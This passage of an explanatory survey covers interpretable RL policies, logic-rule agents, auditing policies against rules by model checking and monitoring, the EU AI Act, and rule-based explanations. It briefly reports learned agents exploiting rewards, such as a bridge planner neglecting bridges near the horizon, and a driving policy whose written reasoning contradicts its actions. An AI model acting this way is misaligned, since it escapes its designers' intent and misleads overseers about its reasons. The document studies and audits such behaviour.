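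The named concepts also made the problem easy to fix. The team removed the opponent from the list of objects and retrained the agent. It could then play with or without a visible opponent, and it scored 17.5 points in the normal game, compared with 17.2 before the change and 16.4 for an ordinary network.

Across nine Atari games, the SCoBots generally did about as well as ordinary networks or better. Some did worse after people removed concepts they considered unnecessary, which suggests that people can remove useful concepts by mistake. In Boxing, the average score was 97 with the full list of concepts and 69 with the shortened one, compared with 90 for the ordinary network.

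### Logic rules with learned weights

Logic rules can also choose the actions themselves. In *BlendRL*, Shindo, Delfosse and colleagues (2024) combined such rules with an ordinary network. One of their test games is Kangaroo, in which a mother kangaroo climbs ladders to rescue her joey while monkeys attack her. A rule for this game reads:

```
0.74  right(X) :- left_of(Player, Ladder), same_floor(Player, Ladder).
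```

The rule recommends moving right if the player is to the left of a ladder on the same floor. Each condition has a degree of truth between 0 and 1, and the number in front is the rule's weight. GPT-4o wrote the rules and the functions that evaluate their conditions, and training adjusted the weights.

A second set of rules decides how much to rely on the network. If β is the network's share of control, the probability of an action a is:

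P(a) = β · P_network(a) + (1 − β) · P_rules(a)

Suppose the rules give "right" a probability of 80% and the network gives it 10%. With no enemy nearby and β = 0.2, the agent moves right 66% of the time. If a monkey approaches and β rises to 0.9, the probability drops to 17%.

In the following scores, 0 is random play and 100 is human play. NUDGE is an earlier method that uses only logic rules.

| Game | DQN | PPO | NUDGE | SCoBots | BlendRL |
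|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kangaroo | 98 | 26 | 112 | 150 | 474 |
| Seaquest | 61 | 15 | −4 | 52 | 95 |
| Donkey Kong | 4 | 28 | 2 | 6 | 48 |

BlendRL did best in all three games, but the size of its lead over ordinary networks depends on the test conditions. When Delfosse and colleagues trained PPO on Kangaroo, it scored 790 points (25 on the scale above) in the current version of the game environment and 13,297 points (444) in an older one. The PPO result in the table is close to the lower score.

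The BlendRL agents also performed better than the PPO agents when the game changed. When Shindo and colleagues removed the enemies or obstacles, the PPO agents received no reward, while the BlendRL agents still received rewards, although the amount varied widely.

BlendRL's rules explain only part of its behaviour. In Kangaroo, the network takes over when a monkey or a coconut is close, which is when a mistake is most dangerous. A reader can see why the network had control but not why the agent jumped. The designers left punching, shooting and jumping over barrels out of the instructions for GPT-4o to test whether the network could make up for missing rules.

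A successor, *GRAIL* (Shindo, Rößler and colleagues, 2026), learns what the words in the rules mean, because a term such as "left of" needs a different definition in each game. In Kangaroo, being left of a ladder is useful only on the same floor. In Skiing, the player has to steer relative to the midpoint between two flags. GRAIL replaces each hand-written definition with a small network that takes the relative position of two objects and returns a degree of truth.

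Training these networks on reward alone could swap the meanings of "left" and "right". To prevent this, a language model writes a general definition of each word, and training penalises differences from it. GRAIL first learns in a simplified game without enemies, where it matched or outperformed both an ordinary PPO network and BlendRL, which uses hand-written definitions. In the full games, the team found trade-offs between collecting reward and completing the main goal.

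### Whose vocabulary the rules use

Extracted rules can only contain the terms given to the extraction method. A decision tree over pixel positions might contain the rule "If the other car is less than 40 pixels away on the right, brake". Anyone can read this rule, but it doesn't show whether the policy yields to cars with the right of way. The policy might also brake for a parked car in the same place, and the tree has no term to distinguish a parked car from one with the right of way.

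The first split in the power-grid tree depends on which of two connection points a particular element is attached to. A grid engineer can interpret this, but a regulator still has to work out how it relates to "security of supply".

One solution is to add the regulator's atoms, such as "has right of way", to the tree's inputs. But this requires a tested labelling function, and its mistakes become part of the extracted rules.

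A tree restricted to the regulator's terms may also lose information that the policy relies on. When Delfosse and colleagues removed relations such as distance from the SCoBots' inputs, their trees did worse in six of nine games. The neural versions did clearly worse in only one, because a network can calculate a distance from two positions, which a tree of simple questions can't do. A tree may have the same problem if it has an atom for "close" but needs to distinguish two metres from three.

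Forcing the policy to use given terms can reduce performance even more. In Seaquest, where a submarine rescues divers and shoots sharks, NUDGE's logic rules did worse than random play. BlendRL recovered the performance by using a neural network for the difficult moments, but this left its decisions in those moments unexplained. GRAIL penalizes differences between a word's learned meaning and its everyday one. A stronger penalty can keep the two close but may reduce the reward, while a weaker one may let them drift apart. In Skiing, the learned meaning of "left" covers a diagonal area above each flag, since the player has to steer before reaching it. Someone who reads only the rule would not expect this.

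A more serious problem is that forced terms can produce a false description with perfect fidelity. For example, the party robot can learn to refuse wine to whoever sits in a certain seat, because the minor always sat there, instead of learning to go by age. If the extraction method has an atom for "minor" but none for the seat, it will produce the rule "If the guest is a minor, don't serve wine". This rule matches every recorded choice and is what the host wanted, but the robot will break it when the guests change places.

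VIPER's Pong experiment may have had the same problem. The network played from images of the whole screen, but the inputs Bastani and colleagues list for the tree describe only the ball and the player's own paddle. If the network followed the opponent's paddle, as the later agents did, the tree could only have expressed this as following the ball. The tree would still have been a good replacement for the network, perhaps even a better player, but it would have described the network incorrectly, and high fidelity in normal games would not have revealed the error.

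More recordings of the same kind don't help, because the two explanations predict the same choices in all of them. Someone has to create situations in which the predictions differ, for example by hiding the opponent or having the guests swap seats. Giving the extraction method more terms than the regulator uses, including ones that should not matter, also helps. The Pong agent's mistake was found because the opponent's paddle was one of those terms.

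### Using rules to guide a new learner

Extracted rules can also help train the next policy. In 2018, *Towards Mixed Optimization for Reinforcement Learning with Program Synthesis* noted that VIPER and the racing-car method stop once they have a readable policy, and proposed using such programs to improve the policy repeatedly.

Veronese, Farinelli and Meli (2026), in *Sample-Efficient Neurosymbolic Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used rules that other researchers had learned from agents' runs on small, easy tasks. They wrote the rules in answer set programming and used them to train DQN agents on harder tasks. One rule, from a five-by-five DoorKey grid with a single key, is:

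```
pickup(X) :- key(X), samecolor(X, Y), door(Y), notcarrying.
```

The extracted rules recommend picking up a key if its colour matches the door's and the agent isn't carrying anything. The rules are incomplete and may be wrong in a larger world, so the method has a confidence setting, ρ, which the team set to 0.8.

When the agent explores, it gives each recommended action the weight ρ and every other action the weight 1 − ρ. With four actions, one of them recommended, the agent picks the recommended one 25% of the time at ρ = 0.5, as if there were no rule. This rises to 57% at ρ = 0.8 and 86% at ρ = 0.95.

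When the agent acts on what it has learned, it multiplies each Q-value by 1 + ε · w, where w is the action's weight and ε is the current share of exploratory moves. With ρ = 0.8 and ε = 0.5, the multiplier for a recommended action is 27% larger than for the others. The difference shrinks to 3% by the time ε has dropped to 0.05, so the agent relies increasingly on its own experience.

Multiplication works as intended only if the Q-values are positive, as they should be in these tasks, where no reward is negative. Penalties for violations could make them negative. At ε = 0.5, a value of −10 would become −14 for a recommended action and −11 for any other, so the agent would tend to avoid what the rules recommend. Combining this method with a normative restraining bolt would therefore require a different formula, for example one that adds a bonus instead of multiplying.

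Veronese and colleagues compared the method with ordinary DQN and with DQN guided by a reward machine, using five training runs for each:

| Task | Result with rules |
|---|---|
| Office world: deliver coffee and mail, or patrol A, B and C | Highest average return of the three methods |
| DoorKey, 8 × 8 grid, one key | About the same as the others |
| DoorKey, 8 × 8 grid, two or four keys | More than twice the return of ordinary DQN |
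| DoorKey, 16 × 16 grid, one or two keys | The only method with an acceptable return in both |
| DoorKey, 16 × 16 grid, four keys | As poor as the others |

Evaluating the rules added 1.3% to 5% to the training time. Most of the benefit came from adjusting the Q-values, while guided exploration mainly helped at the start. Performance was worse when ρ was 0.5 or lower, because the rules had too little influence, and when it was close to 1, because the agent relied too heavily on rules from a simpler world. The team chose 0.8 by experiment, and a new task might need a different value.

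*Sample-efficient Neuro-symbolic Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) extends the approach to PPO. The task designer still has to supply the atoms and the labelling function.

In both methods the rules are only advice, so the finished policy may not follow them. An agent trained with the rule about matching keys might still pick up the wrong key. Even when it picks up the right one, the rule may not be the reason, because the agent has also learned from its own rewards. Anyone who wants to explain the agent's behaviour by citing the rule would first have to test the finished policy against it, as with any other policy.

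## Auditing a policy against the rules

An auditor can test a finished policy against a rule by calculating the probability of a violation, counting violations in sample runs, or watching the policy in use. These audits need different access and support different claims:

| Audit | What the auditor needs | What a good result shows |
|---|---|---|
| Model checking | The policy's action in any state, and a model with the probability of every outcome | The exact probability that the policy keeps the rule in the model |
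| Sample runs | A way to run the policy, and correct labels | An upper limit on the violation rate under the test conditions, at a stated confidence |
| Monitoring in use | Labels from the running system, and a log that nobody can alter | Whether the policy kept the rule on the recorded occasions |

### Calculating the probability of a violation

A Markov decision process leaves the choice of action open. Once a policy fixes the action in every state, the process becomes a Markov chain, which is a set of states with the probabilities of moving between them.

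Gross (2026), in *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC*, illustrates this with a four-state model of treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to an infection. With names added for the first two states, the model is:

| State | Action | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Admitted | a₀ | 70% still ill, 30% survives |
| Admitted | a₁ | 40% still ill, 60% dies |
| Still ill | a₀ | 80% survives, 20% dies |
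| Survived or died | none | No further change |

Suppose the rule is □¬died and the policy always chooses a₀. A patient who is still ill survives with probability 0.8, so a newly admitted patient survives with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.86. A policy that starts with a₁ keeps the rule with probability only 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32. There are no other fixed policies, so no amount of training could meet a requirement of 0.9 in this model.

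If the chain contains loops, the program solves equations instead. Suppose that after each further treatment, half of the patients who were still ill remain ill, 40% survive and 10% die. Their chance of survival, x, then satisfies x = 0.5x + 0.4, which again gives 0.8.

Auditors usually write such requirements in probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL), which adds probability thresholds to temporal operators. For example, the policy that always chooses a₀ satisfies P≥0.85(□¬died). The calculation is exact, but only for the model. If a₀ actually kills 30% of the patients who are still ill, instead of the modeled 20%, the probability of survival falls to 79% and the policy no longer satisfies the formula.

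### What model checking found in two trained policies

*COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026) uses a tool of the same name to check a neural network that plans maintenance for three bridges over 20 years. Each bridge has an inspection rating from 0 (failed) to 9 (excellent). Every year, the network chooses no work, minor repairs, major repairs or replacement for each bridge, within a budget that refills every four years.

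COOL-MC starts in the initial state, queries the network for an action, adds every state that action can lead to, and repeats this for each new state until no more appear. The resulting chain therefore leaves out states that the policy can never reach. The full model had 156,579 states and about 51 million transitions, while the chain for the trained policy had 27,856 states and 227,468 transitions. Building and checking the chain took 51 seconds.

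The probability that at least one bridge fails is 3.55%. The best possible policy in the same model has a failure probability of 0, so the failures are due to the training, not a lack of money. However, most of the model's probabilities are artificial, and it assumes that the ratings are always right. Gross notes that real inspectors' ratings of the same component can differ by several points.

An auditor can also change an input and repeat the calculation. The network takes the current year as an input, and when Gross set it to always be one of the last four years, the probability of failure rose to 7.5%. Gross concludes that the policy had learned to neglect the bridges near the end, since a failure after year 20 is not penalized. Auditing the total reward would probably not have revealed this.

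Another result depends on how an atom is defined. The atom for running out of budget is true only if exactly nothing is left. The probability that this ever happens was about one in a million, which Gross attributes to cautious spending. But in a third of the states, the network chose a combination of repairs that costs 4, and a budget of 10 covers this at most twice between refills. The remaining 2 units keep the atom false, even though the network may go on choosing repairs it can't afford. When it does, the simulator substitutes the first affordable option on its list, which is presumably no work on any bridge. An atom for "chose an unaffordable action" would show whether this happens.

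The larger sepsis model has 717 states and draws on about 17,000 patient records. Across all possible policies, the probability of survival ranges from 63.3% to 87.51%. A network that Gross trained with a shield reached the maximum. Yet in 93.4% of states, its most important input was the amount of fluid the patient had received in the previous four hours. Gross suspects that the network learned to continue or adjust the last dose instead of responding to the patient's condition. That strategy works in the model but may fail on other patients.

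### Counting violations in sample runs

Without a reliable model, the auditor can run the policy and check each trace. Suppose 300 independent runs contain no violation. A policy that breaks the rule in a fraction p of its runs would produce this result with probability (1 − p)³⁰⁰. For p = 1%, that is about 5%, so the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the true rate is no higher than about 1%. As a rule of thumb, this upper limit is 3 divided by the number of runs when all of them are clean. A single violation in 300 runs raises the limit to about 1.6%.

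A small test can miss the bridge policy's failures entirely. The policy fails in 3.55% of runs, so 50 simulated runs have a 16% chance of containing no failure.

Many of the runs may also be irrelevant to the rule. If a car meets a red light in only 10% of its runs, 300 runs test the red-light rule about 30 times. Even if the car never breaks the rule in those 30 runs, the upper limit on the violation rate is still almost 10% of the runs with a red light. An auditor should therefore report how often each rule applied, and stage more situations where it applies if that number is low.

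Repeated attempts also weaken the evidence. A policy with a violation rate of 1% has a 5% chance of passing a test of 300 runs. If a developer trains 20 such policies and submits each to a new test, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes. The auditor needs to know about the failed attempts or retest the final candidate on fresh runs.

Sometimes nobody is allowed to run the policy, as with an untested treatment. Earlier sepsis researchers estimated a policy's value from records of past patients, giving more weight to cases in which doctors had acted as the policy would. These estimates use real outcomes, but Gross points out that they vary with the data and carry no formal guarantee.

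### Monitoring a policy in use

A monitor runs the rule's automaton alongside the policy and records the result. For the party robot, an entry might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Rule | No alcohol for minors, version 3 |
| Facts | guest_is_minor (from the guest list), drink_is_alcoholic (from the barcode) |
| Action | Serve |
| Verdict | Broken |

Serving wine to a minor breaks the rule immediately, but a guest without a snack may still get one before the party ends. The monitor therefore needs a third verdict, "undecided", for duties that have not yet been fulfilled or violated.

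The log is evidence of what happened on those evenings if its facts are right. In the robot-arm study, the simulator's record of true positions exposed the false repair duties, but a real system has no such record. Its operator can keep some of the raw sensor data for people to relabel later, and so estimate how many verdicts are based on false facts.

Monitoring covers conditions no tester thought of, and a large fleet soon produces more runs than any test. But monitoring detects a violation only after it happens, and evidence about one version of a policy doesn't automatically apply to the next.

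### Deriving obligations from expected value

Another approach derives obligations from the value of the agent's options, so no one has to write the rule first. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) applied it to autonomous vehicles, and Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2024), in *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, extended it to learned policies. They use a logic called expected act utilitarianism, in which an agent ought to ensure A if all its optimal actions guarantee A. For an agent that follows one policy throughout, they replace "optimal actions" with "optimal policies".

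In the example, an agent first chooses between K₁ and K₂. K₂ has an expected value of 7.5 and guarantees B. K₁ leads to a second choice, between an option worth 7 that guarantees A and another worth 6.8. K₁ is therefore worth 7, so K₂ is optimal and the agent ought to ensure B.

To check whether an agent has a particular obligation, a program finds the optimal policy for the given rewards, removes every action that policy does not take, and tests the obligation's formula on the Markov chain that remains. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas tried this on a model of a cart balancing a pole, with 50,000 states and over three million transitions. Each obligation for which they list a time took 20 to 25 seconds to check. The result applies to the optimal policy for those rewards, which a trained network may not have learned. To audit the network itself, the chain must be built from the network's own actions.

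The logic can also handle contrary-to-duty obligations, which apply when another duty has been broken. A delivery drone in Shea-Blymyer and Abbas's study should go to a checkpoint, but if the wind blows it north instead, it should return to the start. They forced the drone north and checked the second duty from there. If a policy rarely breaks its first duty, ordinary runs will hardly ever test the second, so an auditor can force the violation in the same way.

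### Changing a policy that fails

The drone's main task is to reach a hospital quickly in high winds. Under the policy with the highest expected reward, 142, it almost always flies over a playground. The designers want it to avoid the playground with a probability of at least 75%. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas kept the rewards fixed and changed the policy in small steps. For each step, they calculated which changes to the action probabilities would most increase either the expected reward or the probability of avoiding the playground.

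| Method | Avoids the playground | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| Original policy | Almost never | 142 |
| Average of both directions at every step | Almost always | Just under 110 |
| Improve avoidance when below 75%, otherwise reward | About 75% of the time | Almost 120 |

With the last method, the probability of compliance moves above and below the required value, so users must check the exact version they deploy. In 24 random gridworlds where the agent also had to learn the rewards, the average probability levelled off slightly below that value.

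The gridworld experiments also show why an audit should record whether a shield was active. Agents that trained behind a shield and optimized only for reward never took a forbidden action during training. Without the shield, their average probability of compliance was below 20%.

*Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* presents a method that starts from a policy that already meets the requirement. The method goes through the states and switches to a more rewarding action if the probability of satisfying the formula from that state stays above the threshold. The paper claims that the resulting policy always meets the requirement and that no change of a single action can improve it. That policy may still be far from the best compliant one. In one six-state test, the method stopped at a value of 26.03, while the best was 78.71. Random exploration helped,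 but in a test with a stricter formula it found the best policy in at most 42 of 100 runs.

The proof that the requirement stays satisfied appears to have a gap, because the method applies the threshold to each state separately. Suppose an agent must reach a goal with a probability of at least 50%, and its first move fails half the time. If the move succeeds, a safe action always reaches the goal, while a more rewarding action reaches it half the time. The method accepts the more rewarding action because 50% meets the threshold from that state, but the probability of reaching the goal from the start is then only 25%. Checking the whole policy from its starting state after every change would prevent this.

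### Whether a regulator would call this an obligation

A regulator's rule applies no matter what the agent gains by breaking it, but in expected act utilitarianism the obligation can change with the rewards. If the option that guarantees A were worth 10 instead of 7, K₁ would become optimal, and the agent would have to ensure A instead of B. By the same definition, the drone has no obligation to avoid the playground. Its optimal policy almost always crosses the playground, so the drone presumably has an obligation to cross it with high probability. A party robot rewarded only for deliveries would have a duty to serve wine to minors if that were the quickest delivery.

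Obligations could instead come from a separate reward that represents what is ethically best. *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* discusses such a reward but doesn't construct it, and acknowledges that the approach may be circular, because deciding which courses of events deserve the highest value may already require a logical statement of what is best. In both studies, the designers wrote the requirement themselves and imposed it on the policy, much as a regulator would, so the obligation comes from the designers and not from the agent's rewards.

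The derivation is still useful as a test of the rewards. If the optimal policy doesn't satisfy the regulator's formula, the engineer knows before training starts that more training on the same rewards won't fix the problem.

Even a rule that people write can miss its purpose. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas wanted to let the drone cross the playground if it visited a checkpoint, where staff inspect its cargo. Their formula requires a 90% probability of visiting the checkpoint if the probability of crossing the playground is at least 75%. A drone that crosses the playground in 74% of its runs and never visits the checkpoint satisfies the formula. The formula also allows the drone to visit the checkpoint after crossing the playground. A closer translation would set a probability threshold for "checkpoint R ¬playground", which a run satisfies if the drone avoids the playground until it has been inspected.

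### Verifying a tree instead of the network

A model checker can query a network in every state of a finite model, but this is impossible if the inputs are continuous. An extracted decision tree is easier to verify, because each leaf covers a region with known borders and specifies a single action. Suppose a car must brake whenever a pedestrian is at a crossing less than 20 metres away, and its tree has three leaves:

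| Conditions | Action |
|---|---|
| Pedestrian, distance under 15 m | Brake |
| Pedestrian, distance 15 m or more | Keep speed |
| No pedestrian | Keep speed |

For each leaf that doesn't brake, the program checks whether the leaf's conditions and the rule's conditions can all be true at once. For the second leaf they can, for example at 17 metres. Raising the tree's limit to 20 metres removes the conflict, and a second check proves that the tree then brakes at every distance the rule covers. Checking rules about several steps also requires a model of how the car and the pedestrian move.

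A proof about the tree covers the network only if the two choose the same action wherever the rule matters, which even high fidelity doesn't guarantee. If the tree replaces the network, the proof applies to the system in use. If the network stays in control, the auditor could try to show that the two rarely differ over a whole run, but this requires runs of the network, which the auditor could test directly against the rule.

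### What European law asks for

The European Union's AI Act sets requirements for high-risk AI systems, which include some safety components of products and systems used in areas such as hiring and credit. Several of its articles correspond to parts of these audits:

| Article | Requirement | What the audits supply |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Testing against metrics and probabilistic thresholds set in advance | A calculated probability, or a limit from sample runs |
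| 12, 19 and 26 | Automatic logs of relevant events, which providers and deployers generally keep for at least six months | The monitor's log |
| 13 | Enough transparency and instructions for deployers to interpret the output and use it properly | The rules, the test conditions and the measured error rates |
| 86 | A clear and meaningful explanation, on request, of the system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements | Facts and rules for an explanation, but not the explanation itself |

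These duties were originally due to start in August 2026 for most systems. An amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed many of them. It entered into force on 27 July, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Leaseurope, a federation of leasing associations, reports that the requirements now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems and from 2 August 2028 to those embedded in products. These dates cover the articles on testing, logs and instructions. The date for Article 86 is less clear, because the article is in a different chapter but depends on the high-risk classification.

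The law firm Cobalt points out that the transparency duties in Article 50 still apply from 2 August 2026. These duties include telling people that they are dealing with an AI system, but not giving reasons for its decisions.

The Act requires less than the methods can provide. It doesn't call for a rulebook in a formal language, a proof, or a log with a verdict for each rule. It also sets no general limit on the probability of a violation, so it doesn't settle whether 3.55% would be acceptable for the bridges. The provider has to choose a threshold that suits the system's purpose and defend it.

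In other respects it requires more. Providers must consider the system's real use and foreseeable misuse, while a model-checking result covers only what is in the model. They must also monitor the system after the sale and design it so that people can oversee it. No proof about a policy can replace either of these. Risks to fundamental rights count even if nobody has written a rule or an atom for them.

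The right to an explanation in Article 86 goes beyond all three audits, but it applies only to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. The decisions must also be based on the stand-alone systems listed in the Act's Annex III, except those for critical infrastructure. A sepsis system would probably be high-risk as a medical device rather than under Annex III, and a bridge planner, if it counted as high-risk at all, would probably fall under the infrastructure exception. People affected by either system would then have no right to an explanation. Most of the Act doesn't apply directly to cars either, but the European Union expects the separate laws on vehicle approval to adopt corresponding requirements eventually.

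Technical standards could settle how much weight a formal proof carries. A provider that follows a harmonised standard, one officially recognised by the EU for this purpose, is presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. But these standards are late, which the EU gives as one reason for the amendment. Standards elsewhere offer precedents. DO-333, a 2011 supplement to the standard for aircraft software, lets manufacturers replace some tests with formal analysis, and ISO/IEC 24029-2 (2023) describes formal methods for assessing the robustness of neural networks. Neither explains how to prove that a learned policy follows a rulebook.

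## Explaining a single decision by the rules that applied

Audits describe how a policy behaves over many runs, but a passenger whose taxi has just turned the wrong way wants to know why it went west instead of east this time, and whether it was allowed to. Neufeld and van Berkel distinguish the causal question of why the agent did A rather than B from the normative question of why it should do A rather than B. The answers can differ. For example, driving west may be right because there is a shelter that way, while the taxi drives west only because most of its passengers in training wanted to go there.

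A contrastive explanation says why an agent took one action instead of an alternative, called the foil. Naming the foil keeps explanations short. Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, studied agents that choose their plans based on explicit beliefs, goals and preferences. In one example, an agent fetches its own staff card to get coffee from the kitchen. The full explanation has six parts, including that Ann, who has coffee in her office, is out, and that the agent prefers kitchen coffee to shop coffee. If someone asks why it fetched its own card instead of a colleague's, the explanation needs only two parts, that the agent has a card and that it prefers to use its own. In tests on 1,000 randomly generated sets of plans, full explanations could grow well beyond ten parts, while the median contrastive explanation stayed about the same length.

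### How the normative narrator works

Neufeld and van Berkel's normative narrator adds an explaining module to the earlier normative supervisor. In each new state, it works as follows:

1. The labeller, which is the system's labelling function, lists the atoms that would be true for each available action.
2. A knowledge base adds facts about the environment, such as that driving north from (0,0) leads to (0,1).
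3. A norm base, which the user writes, supplies the constitutive norms and the duties. Each norm can carry a note in plain English for use in explanations.
4. The solver deolingo works out which duties would be in force for each action, and the narrator counts how many the action would break.
5. The narrator keeps only the actions with the fewest violations.
6. If several actions remain and all of them break something, a second program can compare the values that the broken norms serve, such as safety, and keep the actions that respect the most important one.
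7. The policy chooses from what is left.

The count for an action a adds unmet obligations and breached prohibitions:

Viol(a) = number of p with Op in force and p false + number of p with Fp in force and p true

The narrator can also run during training without restricting the agent. It then punishes every action that step 5 would have removed.

### Why the taxi drove to the shelter

In the taxi example, the passenger asks to go east to a hotel during a hurricane, but the taxi goes west because the value Safety ranks above the value Duty. The rules serving Duty are a duty to be at the destination and a contrary-to-duty obligation, which applies when the taxi is not there, to head there. The rules serving Safety are a duty to be at a safe place in an emergency and a similar obligation to head for one.

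The rulebook also contains a permission not to be at the destination in an emergency. Neufeld and van Berkel leave it out of the worked explanation because they want to show a conflict. Working through the rules gives these counts:

| Move | Duties broken without the permission | Count | Count with the permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| West, towards the shelter | Be at a safe place; be at the destination; head for the destination | 3 | 1 |
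| East, towards the hotel | Be at a safe place; head for safety; be at the destination | 3 | 2 |
| North, also towards the hotel | Same as east | 3 | 2 |

Without the permission, the three moves tie, so the narrator uses the values to break the tie. East and north serve Duty but harm Safety, and west does the opposite, so only west remains. With the permission, west would win on the count alone. The explanation would also be simpler, because the hurricane would have suspended the duty to drive to the hotel.

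The passenger's explanation has two tiers, a structure that Neufeld and van Berkel take from the philosopher Ralph Johnson's theory of argument. The illative tier gives the reasons for each action. It lists the brute facts (driving west leads towards safety), the institutional facts (there is an emergency), the duties in force and the number of violations.

The dialective tier explains why the reasons for the foil were not enough. It starts with a trace that a second tool, xclingo, assembles from the notes on the norms. For west, the trace runs from the hurricane to the emergency, then to the duty to be at a safe place, and then to the duty to head for one, which the taxi fulfils. A parallel branch shows that the taxi has a passenger and is neither at the destination nor heading there. The comparison of values follows.

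The paper's sample rule doesn't match its published result. The rule treats a move as opposed to Safety if the move breaks the duty to be at a safe place, but all three moves break that duty. The result makes sense only if the program instead compares the moves on the duty to head for safety.

### What the rules cost the taxi service

Neufeld and van Berkel trained an agent for two million steps and measured its behaviour over 100 episodes, with the permission in the rulebook. The violations are averages per episode:

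| | Without the narrator | With the narrator |
|---|---|---|
| Passengers delivered | 98% | 55% |
| Not at a safe place | 10.01 | 7.98 |
| Not heading for safety | 6.97 | 0 |
| Not at the destination | 2.66 | 6.24 |
| Not heading for the destination | 0.39 | 0 |

Deliveries fell because the taxi sometimes waited at a safe place until the episode ended.

The increase from 2.66 to 6.24 steps probably reflects normal driving with a passenger on board, not a second drawback of the narrator. The taxi breaks the duty to be at the destination at every step of an ordinary trip, except during a hurricane, when the permission lifts that duty. With the narrator, the taxi never failed to head for the destination when it had to. Without the narrator, it presumably made more of its trips during hurricanes, when these steps didn't count as violations.

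### Where counting goes wrong

As in the earlier supervisor, all norms count equally, and the narrator uses the values only to break ties. Suppose the taxi company adds a duty to follow the passenger's directions, and the permission is still missing. Going west now breaks four duties and going east still breaks three, so the narrator removes west and sends the taxi to the hotel in a hurricane. The ranking of Safety above Duty isn't used because there is no tie. An author could cause the same change by splitting one duty into two.

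Graded penalties avoid some of this. Merhout and Inclezan (2026), in *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents*, use them in a program that schedules hospital nurses. Ignoring a nurse's preference adds 3 penalty points, and understaffing a shift adds 5 plus the number of missing nurses. A night shift with one nurse instead of three therefore adds 7 points, more than ignoring two preferences (6) but less than ignoring three (9), so enough small violations can still outweigh a dangerous one.

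To explain a decision, the program forbids it, computes a new schedule and reports which rules the new schedule breaks. When asked why Howard did not get the day shift on 8 February, it reports that Yanni, who prefers days, would have had to work that night. In this case the search for the best alternative didn't finish within its five-second limit, so the program used the last schedule it had found. The explanation still includes the claim that all possible schedules would break some rule, which an unfinished search can't establish. There is also a note that other schedules might break different rules, but it doesn't mention that one might break none.

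The narrator's trace fully explains a choice if only one action passes the filter. If several pass, the trace doesn't explain the choice among them, and neither does a shield's log. For example, if east and north both lead towards the hotel in calm weather, the trace doesn't show why the taxi went east.

An agent may also learn to break a norm now to avoid more violations later. The narrator compares only the violations at the current step, so it can't explain such a choice. Neufeld and van Berkel plan to add explanations that cover expected violations over a period.

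### Explaining an opaque policy in the user's words

The narrator needs a rulebook, whereas *Bridging the Gap* (Sreedharan, Soni and colleagues, 2020) starts from words for concepts that the user considers important. The user gives examples of states where each concept is true and where it is false, and a classifier learns to recognise it. The agent's model of the task can be a neural network or a simulator, as long as the program can try out actions in it.

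The main example is the video game Montezuma's Revenge. The agent plans to jump over a skull to reach a key, at a total cost of 20. A user proposes two alternatives. Walking left into the skull fails, and the program's explanation is that moving left requires no skull on the left. Attacking the skull, a move the researchers added to the game, works but costs at least 500 when the skull is there.

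The program finds such a condition by elimination. It begins with all the concepts that were false when the move failed, for example "no skull on the left", "on a ladder" and "holding the key". It then samples similar states in which moving left works. If the agent can move left without holding the key, holding the key is not a condition, so the program crosses it off. If it crosses off every concept, it reports that the user's vocabulary is missing a word.

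Sreedharan and colleagues warn that, because the user chose the concepts, explanations could easily confirm what the user already believes. The program therefore calculates the probability that each condition is correct, allowing for classifier errors. A simplified calculation that ignores those errors shows why common concepts are hard to confirm. Suppose a concept starts with a 50% chance of being a condition and is true in all ten sampled states where the move works. The probability rises to 99.9% if the concept is true in half of all states, but only to 74% if it is true in 90% of them. In one of the team's Montezuma tests, the program gave the correct condition, "not on the rope", a probability of only 51%, because the agent is rarely on the rope.

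The team also tested the explanations on people playing Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes a box to a target. In this version, the player first had to turn on a switch. After an invalid move, 23 players read which condition they hadn't met, and 25 saw a saliency map, which highlighted part of the image. The first group finished in 44 seconds on average and the second in 134 seconds, even though the highlighted area always included the switch. This is good evidence that words can explain a task better than highlighted images. But the players were learning the rules of the game, so the test doesn't show that they understood an agent's policy.

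These explanations can also include rules, since the method can treat breaking a hard safety constraint as a failed action. If serving alcohol to a minor counted as a failure, the program could tell the host that serving wine requires an adult guest. This explains what is wrong with the alternative, but not necessarily why a learned policy avoided it. Sreedharan and colleagues assume that the agent reasons soundly from its model, which a learned policy may not do.

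### Symbols as a common language

Kambhampati, Sreedharan and colleagues (2021) make a general case for this approach in *Symbols as a Lingua Franca for Bridging Human-AI Chasm*. They argue that people need symbols to communicate with an AI system, whether or not the system needs them for its own reasoning. The alternatives are to learn the machine's internal representations or to exchange raw data such as videos and highlighted images, which takes too much mental effort in complex tasks. The symbols must already mean something to people, which rules out abstractions that a machine invents for its own efficiency. People can also use the symbols to give the system advice, and they cite restraining bolts and reward machines as examples.

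They acknowledge that classifiers for such symbols will be noisy and that any initial vocabulary will be incomplete. If a system surpasses people at a task, even the human vocabulary may be too small, and the machine would have to teach people new concepts.

### Fluent explanations can be unfaithful

An explanation is faithful if it reflects what led to the decision. In *Faithful Language-Based Explanations for Decision-Making Agents*, Admoni (2026) warns that natural-language explanations can be fluent and persuasive without being faithful. A well-written norm base creates the same risk for rule-based explanations, because a program can attach the norm base's notes to any action that complies, even if the norms played no part in choosing that action.

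*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola et al., 2026) examined driving policies that write out their reasoning before they output a path. The text describes the scene and names and justifies a manoeuvre. When the researchers inserted a cyclist into a camera image, one policy wrote that it needed to slow down but then sped up.

To reduce such contradictions, the team trained a policy with a critic that checks five links between the scene, the text and the path. A model acting as judge rated the whole chain consistent in 61% of about 20,000 driving scenes from Germany, compared with 43% for a policy trained only on path accuracy. In 66 scenes with inserted hazards, the new policy's reasoning and path were both appropriate in only five (7.6%), compared with three (about 4.5%) for the others. These counts are too small to show an improvement.

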